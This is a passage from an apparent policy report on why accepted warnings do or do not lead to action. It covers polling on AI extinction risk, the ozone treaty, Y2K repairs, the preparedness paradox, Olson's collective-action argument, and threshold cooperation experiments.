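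American opinion on guns in 2022 followed part of this pattern. In June, shortly after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 percent of voters called gun policy extremely important. Four months later, the figure had fallen by 17 points, while no other issue had changed by a statistically meaningful amount (Gallup 2022). Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, and some voters may have cared less because they thought the government had done something. The poll results don't show whether this caused the drop or whether voters lost interest with the problem mostly unsolved, as in Downs's account.

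Public concern about the economy doesn't follow the cycle and can stay high for years. More than half of Americans named an economic problem in every Gallup reading from March 2008 to August 2013. Downs had allowed for this, because he meant his theory for problems that don't hurt most people most of the time and whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Climate change fits that description well, and so does AI at the moment.

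### Partisan sorting

Partisan sorting, in which people adopt their party's view of a risk, seems to be happening with AI. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Liberals and conservatives hardly differed then, at 42 and 45 percent. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals are now concerned, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, at 44 percent. In a September 2026 poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

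Partisan sorting makes it harder to pass laws that need votes from both parties, but it can't explain much of the low priority voters give these risks. Even if half of voters were Democrats, and all of the 6 percent who put climate change in their top two issues were Democrats, 88 percent of Democrats would still have chosen two other issues. Voters also ranked AI low before their views on it sorted by party.

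### Doubt that one's own action matters

One person's vote or donation has almost no effect on the climate, so someone who wants the problem solved may reasonably spend the effort elsewhere. The low guesses in the 125-country survey matter because people who think others won't contribute have even less reason to do so themselves. Andre and his colleagues found that people who expected a larger share of their fellow citizens to contribute were more willing to contribute too. That could be because generous people expect others to be generous. But in an earlier experiment with several thousand Americans, the same economists told some participants how many others were trying to fight global warming, and this modestly increased what they gave to a climate charity.

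The evidence on AI is less direct. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly at 31 percent, the lowest of any country in the survey, compared with an average of 54 percent. People who trust neither group may well doubt that voting or protesting about AI would achieve anything, though neither survey included that question.

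Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is consistent with this explanation. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it. In October, 30 percent of voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote. Residents can sometimes stop a data centre by going to a planning meeting, which they can't do with a new AI model. But a data centre is nearby, visible and possibly bad for electricity bills, so it would get attention even if nobody could stop it.

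### Believing that AI could cause extinction

The clearest comparison of how many people believe in AI risk and how many give it priority comes from a single poll. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published in the American political magazine The Argument, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

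Believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to how people ranked it. If 27 percent thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI in their top two, only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. So roughly 7 percent of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7 percent figure could be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent.

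The magazine's public summary leaves out the wording of both questions, and the wording could matter a lot. "Likely" could mean within ten years or within a thousand, while priority questions are usually about the country's problems today. A voter who expects disaster in 2060 can sensibly answer "inflation", and it is unfair to say that this voter doesn't care.

The public warnings of September 2026, in which a senior AI safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, were a natural test of whether alarming news would change this. Polls taken afterwards found widespread support for caution:

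- In the *Politico* poll of 13–15 September, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted to continue. About half thought that the AI leaders issuing warnings were sincere, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products.
- In Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Thirty percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
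- In October, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

AI still ranked well behind other issues in AP-NORC's October ranking, at 35 percent, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. In Gallup's survey that month, about half of voters called the economy and health care extremely important, and 47 percent said the same of Iran.

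SmarterArticles concludes that belief in the risk rose after the warnings but behaviour did not change. Neither claim is well established. To show that belief rose, it compares a 2025 poll in which 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity with the *Politico* poll, in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The polls asked different questions, and many people would call a 10 percent chance of extinction a moderate risk without calling extinction likely. Its main evidence on behaviour is that only about 300 people joined the largest AI safety protest to date, in London, but that march took place in February, before the warnings. Gallup's September survey can't resolve the question either, because it began a week before the warnings.

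### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

Survey answers about extinction may be shallow, because people who are asked an unfamiliar question often give an answer they haven't thought about before and won't think about again. In an older YouGov poll, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 percent thought the same of an act of God and 25 percent of an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public calls extinction by aliens likely, the 27 percent in The Argument's poll may not mean much.

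The question "How concerned are you?" is also ambiguous. Two people who would give the same odds of extinction may answer differently, one saying "very" because it would be terrible and the other "not at all" because it seems improbable.

Shallow answers are probably not the whole explanation, because people don't seem to give much more priority to AI risks that are easier to imagine, such as losing a job. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Yet only 1 percent of Americans named unemployment as the country's most important problem in September. Timing explains this more easily than shallow answers do, since most of the job losses people expect have not happened yet.

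Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks opinion could move quickly once people see the effects of AI in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. A response after the crisis might still do a lot of good for job losses, but it would be useless against extinction.

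### When a low ranking doesn't prevent action

Governments do many things that few voters think about. British farmers cut their antibiotic use deeply even though antibiotic resistance never became a major election issue, because officials, industry bodies and supermarkets cared enough about it. A law requiring AI safety standards would start with unusually little public opposition, since only 9 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll oppose the idea.

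Small groups can also have disproportionate influence if they vote or donate based on a single issue. Four percent of American voters is several million people. If even a tenth of them chose candidates based on AI alone, they could decide a close race.

But politicians have to believe that such voters exist. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent chose AI and data centres. Judging by Echelon's poll two months later, they understood voters' priorities well.

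Low public priority also helps organised opponents of action. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies are most likely to get their way on issues that voters ignore, because companies have expertise and lobbyists, and politicians have little to fear from the public. An official who wants to act on a neglected risk may therefore face little resistance from the public but strong resistance from the companies that would have to pay.

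## Ozone depletion and Y2K, where accepted warnings led to timely action

Companies that would have to pay for action can delay it for years, as the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did after scientists warned that these gases destroy ozone. But governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. In the late 1990s, governments and companies repaired many computer systems that might have failed on 1 January 2000 (the Y2K problem). Both warnings were believed and acted on before most of the forecast harm could occur, though people still disagree about how much harm Y2K would have done.

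### The 1974 warning and the first limits

Most ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Manufacturers liked CFCs for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was also what made them dangerous:

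1. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The new molecule meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which can then attack more ozone.

One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

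Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called the theory unproven and wanted more research before any ban. But it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. Spray cans were the easiest use to restrict, because other propellants were cheap and many shoppers had already stopped buying the cans. CFCs in refrigerators, foam and cleaning solvents had no cheap substitutes, and these uses kept growing. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, then shelved them under President Reagan. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss also fell, from about 16 percent in 1979 to between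 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

### Agreement before the science was settled

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025). They promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley had fallen by about 40 percent each October. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in the winds or the solar cycle.

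Chlorine turned out to be the cause. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring. An expedition that flew instruments into the hole from Chile found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low. NASA announced the results on 30 September 1987, two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

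Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. They relied instead on models of a gradual worldwide loss of ozone, which nobody had clearly observed. But scientists had been testing the basic chemistry for 13 years, so they were mostly uncertain about how large the harm would be and when it would occur. Waiting for proof was also risky, because any CFCs released in the meantime would stay in the air for decades.

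### How the treaty works

The 1987 treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine from rising in the stratosphere, but governments repeatedly tightened the rules.

| Year | Main change for rich countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve the use of five CFCs by 1999 |
| 1990 | End the use of CFCs by 2000 |
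| 1992 | End the use of CFCs by 1996, and start to limit their first replacements, HCFCs |
| 2007 | End most use of HCFCs by 2020, ten years earlier than planned |
| 2016 | Reduce HFCs, the next replacements |

According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), HFCs do not deplete ozone but are very powerful greenhouse gases. The 2016 Kigali Amendment therefore mainly protects the climate.

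The treaty is fairly easy to revise. Panels of experts report on the science and the available technology at least every four years, and members can then vote to speed up the schedule for any gas the treaty already covers. The vote binds every member without further ratification, though adding a new gas takes a formal amendment that each country has to ratify. The ease of revision helped governments agree in 1987, because they could start with a moderate cut and correct it as they learned more.

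The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. A country that refused to join could lose both its suppliers and its customers, and the penalty grew as more countries joined.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* says that three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out much of the fund's work. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

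The rules still need to be enforced. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that countries had supposedly stopped making, had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell again.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont said in 1986 that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFCs, but still opposed a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, including the United States. On 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

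DuPont said it was keeping its old promise to follow the science. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that it also had good commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it was well placed to develop substitutes. The substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them unless the law made CFCs scarce. DuPont had largely stopped its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. It also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave its European competitors free to sell CFCs. An international treaty removed that disadvantage.

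Both explanations are probably partly right. DuPont's commercial interests changed little between 4 and 24 March, so they can't explain the sudden reversal, whereas the panel's report can. But the treaty had already made the decision much cheaper. A company that got most of its income from CFCs might have found more reasons to doubt the same report.

### The ozone layer in 2026

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the last full assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, in 2022. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full report as due at the end of this year.

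The size of the hole varies greatly with the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades. The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak season and was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the polar vortex was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole one or two million square miles larger (about 10 to 20 percent) if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

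In 2009, Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol. In their simulation, CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

The treaty still exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected feedstock use to decline and only about 0.5 percent of the chemicals to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April study that found feedstock use had instead grown by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that members postponed a decision on feedstocks.

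Funding is also tighter. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The treaty's experts had first estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, according to the trade publication Refindustry. But countries have already phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, and much of the fund's remaining work concerns HFCs, so a shortage would probably harm the climate more than the ozone layer.

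### The two-digit date fault

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. Many programs would read 00 as 1900. To find the age of someone born in 1935, a pension program might subtract 35 from the current two-digit year. It would get 64 in 1999 and −35 in 2000. Similar errors could affect interest payments, expiry dates and anything else that depended on the difference between two dates.

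The New York Review of Books explained in 1999 that the solution was simple in principle. Programmers had to find every two-digit year and put 19 or 20 in front of it. But dates were buried in many places in many kinds of program. There were also about 50 billion chips inside medical devices, factory controls and other equipment, and nobody knew how many of them had the fault.

Specialists had known about the Y2K problem for decades. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999), later a computer scientist at Cambridge, recalls working in 1986 at a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that the system would start to fail in 1999, first for 180-day deposits, then for 90-day deposits and finally for ordinary current accounts. Senior managers replied angrily that the board had approved the plan and nothing could change. The boss resigned, and the bank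 later spent a fortune on repairs.

### How governments and companies prepared

Governments took up the problem only in the late 1990s, by which time, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), it was too late to fix everything cheaply. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate the American effort. It brought in the heads of more than 20 large companies and organisations, and ran two "action weeks" to alert small businesses. Britain created an agency called Action 2000. Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was.

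Estimates of the total cost run as high as $500 billion worldwide. Companies paid for most of this themselves, partly because they feared lawsuits. A jury would have had little sympathy for a firm that knew about the fault and didn't fix it. The deadline of 1 January 2000 also helped, because managers who put off the work in 1997 knew that the date would not change.

Very little failed on 1 January 2000. In Australia, the worst reported fault was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions a US spy satellite that was out of action for a few days.

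One of the most harmful errors went unnoticed for months. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results before staff discovered the fault in May 2000. Four of them had babies with Down's syndrome after the hospital told them their risk was low.

### Whether the repairs were necessary

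Many programmers who worked on Y2K believe they prevented serious failures. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, said in January 2000 that the world as people knew it would have ended if everyone had stopped working on the problem two years earlier. The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. Both men had a reputation to protect, because Koskinen had led the council and Quiggin had publicly called the spending wasteful before 2000.

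Quiggin argues that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and dealt with other faults as they appeared, an approach called "fix on failure". His main evidence is that there were few problems in Italy, which had prepared little, or among American small businesses, many of which had done nothing. Before the date change, Anderson had noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending more than £100 million each while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing.

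Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries used fewer computers or benefited from work done elsewhere. Quiggin calls the first argument absurd for a country as rich as Italy, and rejects the second because officials had insisted that every organisation must check its own devices. But Anderson's survey of Cambridge University gives the second argument some support. Scanners and other major equipment there would have failed without new software, which the manufacturers supplied in time. A manufacturer that fixes a standard product can help customers everywhere, even those unaware of the problem. Italy had also worked on its critical systems, so its experience is evidence that a smaller effort would have been enough, rather than that no effort was needed.

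The same survey supports Quiggin on ordinary equipment. The university had more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes, which ran everything from hotels to particle accelerators. Anderson found that none of the bugs discovered by December 1999 would have had a serious effect on the university's operations, even if staff had ignored them until January. Most affected machines only needed someone to reset the date.

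Quiggin's other evidence comes from 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35 percent of failures to occur before January 2000. No critical system was known to have failed, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That is slightly too strong, because even if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none. On Gartner's figure, five or six more would then have been expected in 2000. Accounting programs also process dates in the next financial year, which a power station's controls generally don't. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore good evidence against a general collapse, but it couldn't rule out a few serious failures.

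The best evidence of what the Y2K work prevented would come from the repairs. Programmers often tested a copy of a system by setting its clock forward to 2000. A record of what went wrong in the unrepaired copies, and how long each fault took to fix, would show fairly directly what the work had averted. Some organisations must have had such records, but Anderson complained that many refused to share their findings. Clinton's council reported surveys in which over 70 percent of companies had experienced Y2K faults before January 2000, almost all without the public noticing. This suggests that the bug was common and that most cases were easy to fix.

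The answer probably depends on the system. A shop could correct a wrong date on an invoice in an afternoon, so it lost little by waiting. A bank that waited could have needed years to change its main software, and might not have survived that long. Sheffield is an awkward case for both approaches, because the hospital could not fix a failure that nobody had noticed.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the comments on *Y2K*, a post he wrote 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that the work was a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. One reader, who had written software for medical laboratories, described finding faults that could have delayed urgent tests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much organisations spent on everything else.

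### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox makes a warning look exaggerated once people have acted on it, but the absence of harm is then only weak evidence that the warning was false. Suppose an observer initially thinks a warning is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the preparations have a 90 percent chance of preventing the harm. If it is false, no harm will occur anyway. When no harm occurs, the observer should still think there is a 47 percent chance that the warning was true, because that outcome was almost equally likely either way.

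Places that did not prepare are much more informative. If a warning has a 50 percent chance of being true, and a true warning would mean an 80 percent chance of serious failures in an unprepared country, then the absence of failures there should lower the probability that the warning was true to 17 percent. Quiggin's comparison with Italy is therefore a better test of Y2K than the quiet New Year in the United States. The comparison also shows how people can misuse the paradox. An official who answers every criticism with "nothing happened because we prepared" has offered no evidence unless the official can also explain what happened where nobody prepared.

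Y2K passes this test only in part. The paradox is a good defence of the repairs to large, old systems. Few organisations left such systems alone, so the quiet outcome is little evidence of what would have happened without repairs. The argument works poorly for the spending on small businesses and household devices, because many people did nothing about those and had no trouble.

The ozone treaty is less vulnerable to the paradox because some of the harm did appear. Scientists can still measure the hole and the chlorine that causes it every year, and calculate how much larger the hole would be without the treaty. Even so, in November the Ozone Secretariat felt it had to explain why a very large hole was compatible with recovery.

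The paradox also distorts the historical record. Suppose societies receive 100 accurate warnings and prevent the harm in 50 cases. If people later remember 45 of the disasters but recognise only 10 of the successes, they will think accurate warnings fail 82 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. Any collection of famous ignored warnings probably has this bias, which makes societies look worse at prevention than they are. Forgotten false alarms create a separate selection effect.

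The paradox affects officials differently depending on who gets the blame. It discouraged central bankers from stopping the boom before 2008, but it protected those who spent money on Y2K, because they could always credit their repairs if the New Year passed without trouble. Anyone who had argued for doing less could have lost their career if systems had failed, and had little to gain otherwise.

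A careful review afterwards could correct some of these errors, but few governments attempted one. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on Y2K, but its 17-page official report on the results did not compare costs and benefits.

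## Who pays and who moves first

A company that repaired its computers before 2000 paid for the work and kept most of the benefit. People who cut emissions or go without an antibiotic bear the whole burden of doing so, but most of the benefit goes to others, and each of them gets only a tiny part. They can all agree that action is necessary and still wait for somebody else to act.

### Concentrated losers and scattered beneficiaries

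The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few people with a lot to lose usually organise better than many people who each have a little to gain. Suppose a regulation would cost ten companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. It would save $2 billion and cost $1 billion, so the country should adopt it. But a company that spends $5 million on lobbying and raises the chance of defeating the regulation by 10 percentage points saves $10 million on average. A citizen who campaigns for the regulation for a day gives up more than $20 worth of time, and could instead do nothing and still get the $20 if other people won the campaign, which economists call free riding.

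Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, was one of the world's largest producers of CFCs, and its exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how strongly the company influenced the British government, which helped to lead European opposition to limits on CFCs. Many more people stood to avoid skin cancer, but none of them knew who they were. By 1990 ICI had realised that it could make money from substitutes, and European governments were asking for a complete phase-out.

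Scattered people are less helpless than Olson's argument can make them seem. American shoppers cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half in the 1970s, although no single shopper could affect the ozone layer. Sunstein thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans required almost no sacrifice.

### Why the United States backed Montreal and rejected Kyoto

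Olson also described an exception, the "privileged group", in which one member gains enough from a shared benefit to justify paying the whole cost itself. The United States was in that position on ozone but not on climate change. The table gives the estimates of American costs and benefits that Sunstein compares. The Montreal Protocol estimates came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Kyoto Protocol estimates came from William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

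| US estimates, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, US acts alone | about 0 | 325 | −325 |

Each dollar the United States spent on the Montreal cuts would have returned about $65 even if no other country had joined, while each dollar spent on Kyoto would have returned about 4 cents even if every member had complied. The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the gap is far too large for inflation to matter.

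Most of the Montreal Protocol's estimated benefit rested on a forecast that uncontrolled CFCs would cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The EPA used a low discount rate to value those distant deaths, and it may have wanted the treaty to look good. Even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits to the United States of acting alone would still have been more than six times the cost.

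If the United States had acted alone, however, it would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. The EPA expected the world to lose 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States acted and 1.9 percent under the treaty. By 2100 the losses would be 50, 49 and 1.2 percent. The United States therefore had good reason to move first and then press others to follow. When it began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because the United States had already done so.

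Kyoto's estimated benefits were small mainly because the treaty set no limits for developing countries and required only modest cuts from rich ones. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by just 0.03°C by 2100. They estimated the total cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, so their figures are evidence against that treaty rather than against preventing climate change.

The treaty also divided the costs very unevenly. Russia had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, but they had already fallen 30 percent below that level when its economy shrank, so it could sell the permits it didn't need. Germany promised a cut of 8 percent after its emissions had fallen by 10 percent, largely because East German industry had collapsed. The United States would have had to make by far the most expensive cuts. In July 1997, months before governments met in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to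 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

These estimates were controversial. An early Clinton administration analysis estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to an average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 a year per household. Nordhaus and Boyer's figures implied that the whole world would lose money on the treaty, but the economist Scott Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change. But Sunstein's explanation could be right even if the numbers were badly wrong, because it depends on what American officials believed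 at the time.

A more serious objection is that a country's total does not show who pays within it. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* questions Sunstein's reliance on nationwide estimates. If Olson is right, a treaty that benefits a country overall can still fail because it would ruin a few well-organised industries. The Montreal Protocol was hardly a test of this in the United States, because DuPont had come to favour an international limit by 1986.

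Making emissions cuts cheaper wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, agreed that a global system of incentives would lower the total cost, but thought it much less likely to change which countries benefit. Countries that expect little damage would still have little reason to join unless others paid or penalised them. The Montreal Protocol did both, through its fund for poorer countries and its restrictions on trade with non-members. Barrett (2010) argues in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that targets like Kyoto's don't work because they lack credible enforcement.

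Moving first can also be expensive if customers or factories go elsewhere. Mortgage lenders faced this problem before 2008, and AI developers racing one another face it now. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions reduced that risk.

### Raising a fixed sum to avoid a loss

Two treaties differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one difference. An experiment can change one thing at a time, though only in a much simpler setting. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player secretly chose to put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the group raised at least €120, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept what they had left. If it raised less, all the players faced the same risk of losing everything they had left. That risk was 90, 50 or 10 percent,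 and ten groups played at each level.

| Risk of losing everything | Average kept if everyone pays €20 | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that faced a 10 percent risk were right not to pay, because reaching the target cost more than the average loss. At 50 percent, paying and not paying were equally good on average. Paying was clearly better only at 90 percent, and half the groups at that risk still failed to reach the target.

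Most of those groups fell only slightly short, which left their players worse off on average than if no one had tried. A player who had paid €18 had €22 left and a 90 percent chance of losing it, and so kept about €2 on average. In a group that paid nothing, the same player would have kept €4. A player who fully believes in the danger therefore still has a good reason to stop paying if they doubt that the others will pay.

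Communication seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar experiment in which exchanging messages improved the results, even in groups of people from different cultures. The messages helped cooperative players keep going when the group fell behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

Differences in wealth affect who pays. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the game with starting sums from €20 to €60 and found that poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

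### Uncertainty about the danger point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people cooperate better when they know the exact threshold for disaster. They put 400 German students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip contributed earned each player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, then chose privately how much to give. The researchers didn't tell them that the game was about climate change.

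When players knew that the threshold was 150, 18 of 20 groups reached it. In the two groups that failed, a single player had broken a pledge. When players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. In some games the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, but this uncertainty made no significant difference.

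In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, groups of players proposed contributing an average of 166 chips and pledged 158, but contributed 77.

A calculation for a single chip explains why. If the group has already contributed 100 chips and the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and earns each of them another €0.05. The buyer pays €1 and gets back €0.20, while the group gains €2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, although everyone would do better if all contributed. With a known threshold, the last chip needed saves its buyer €15, so a player who expects the others to keep their pledges does better by keeping their own.

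Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They calculated that this should happen when the range of possible thresholds is wider than 15.8 chips, because another €1 chip is then worth less than €1 to the buyer.

| Where the threshold could be | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
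|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The results changed sharply where the theory predicted. The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the 140–160 game suffered it.

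A warning that arrives partway through might help a group avoid catastrophe if it is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in Australia playing a ten-round game much like Milinski's. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while groups told only that it was between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent chance. Other groups started with the same wide range but received a surprise warning halfway through. A precise warning, which narrowed the range to $108–$132, raised the chance to 61 percent. With a vaguer warning, which narrowed it to $84–$156, the chance was 38 percent.

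The precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, but the rise from 42 to 61 percent could still be chance, since only ten groups played each version. Players tended to aim for the middle of the range. A group needed $132, or $22 from each player, to be completely safe, and only two of the ten groups reached it. Most groups paid about $20 each and accepted roughly even odds of disaster.

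### What student games can show about states

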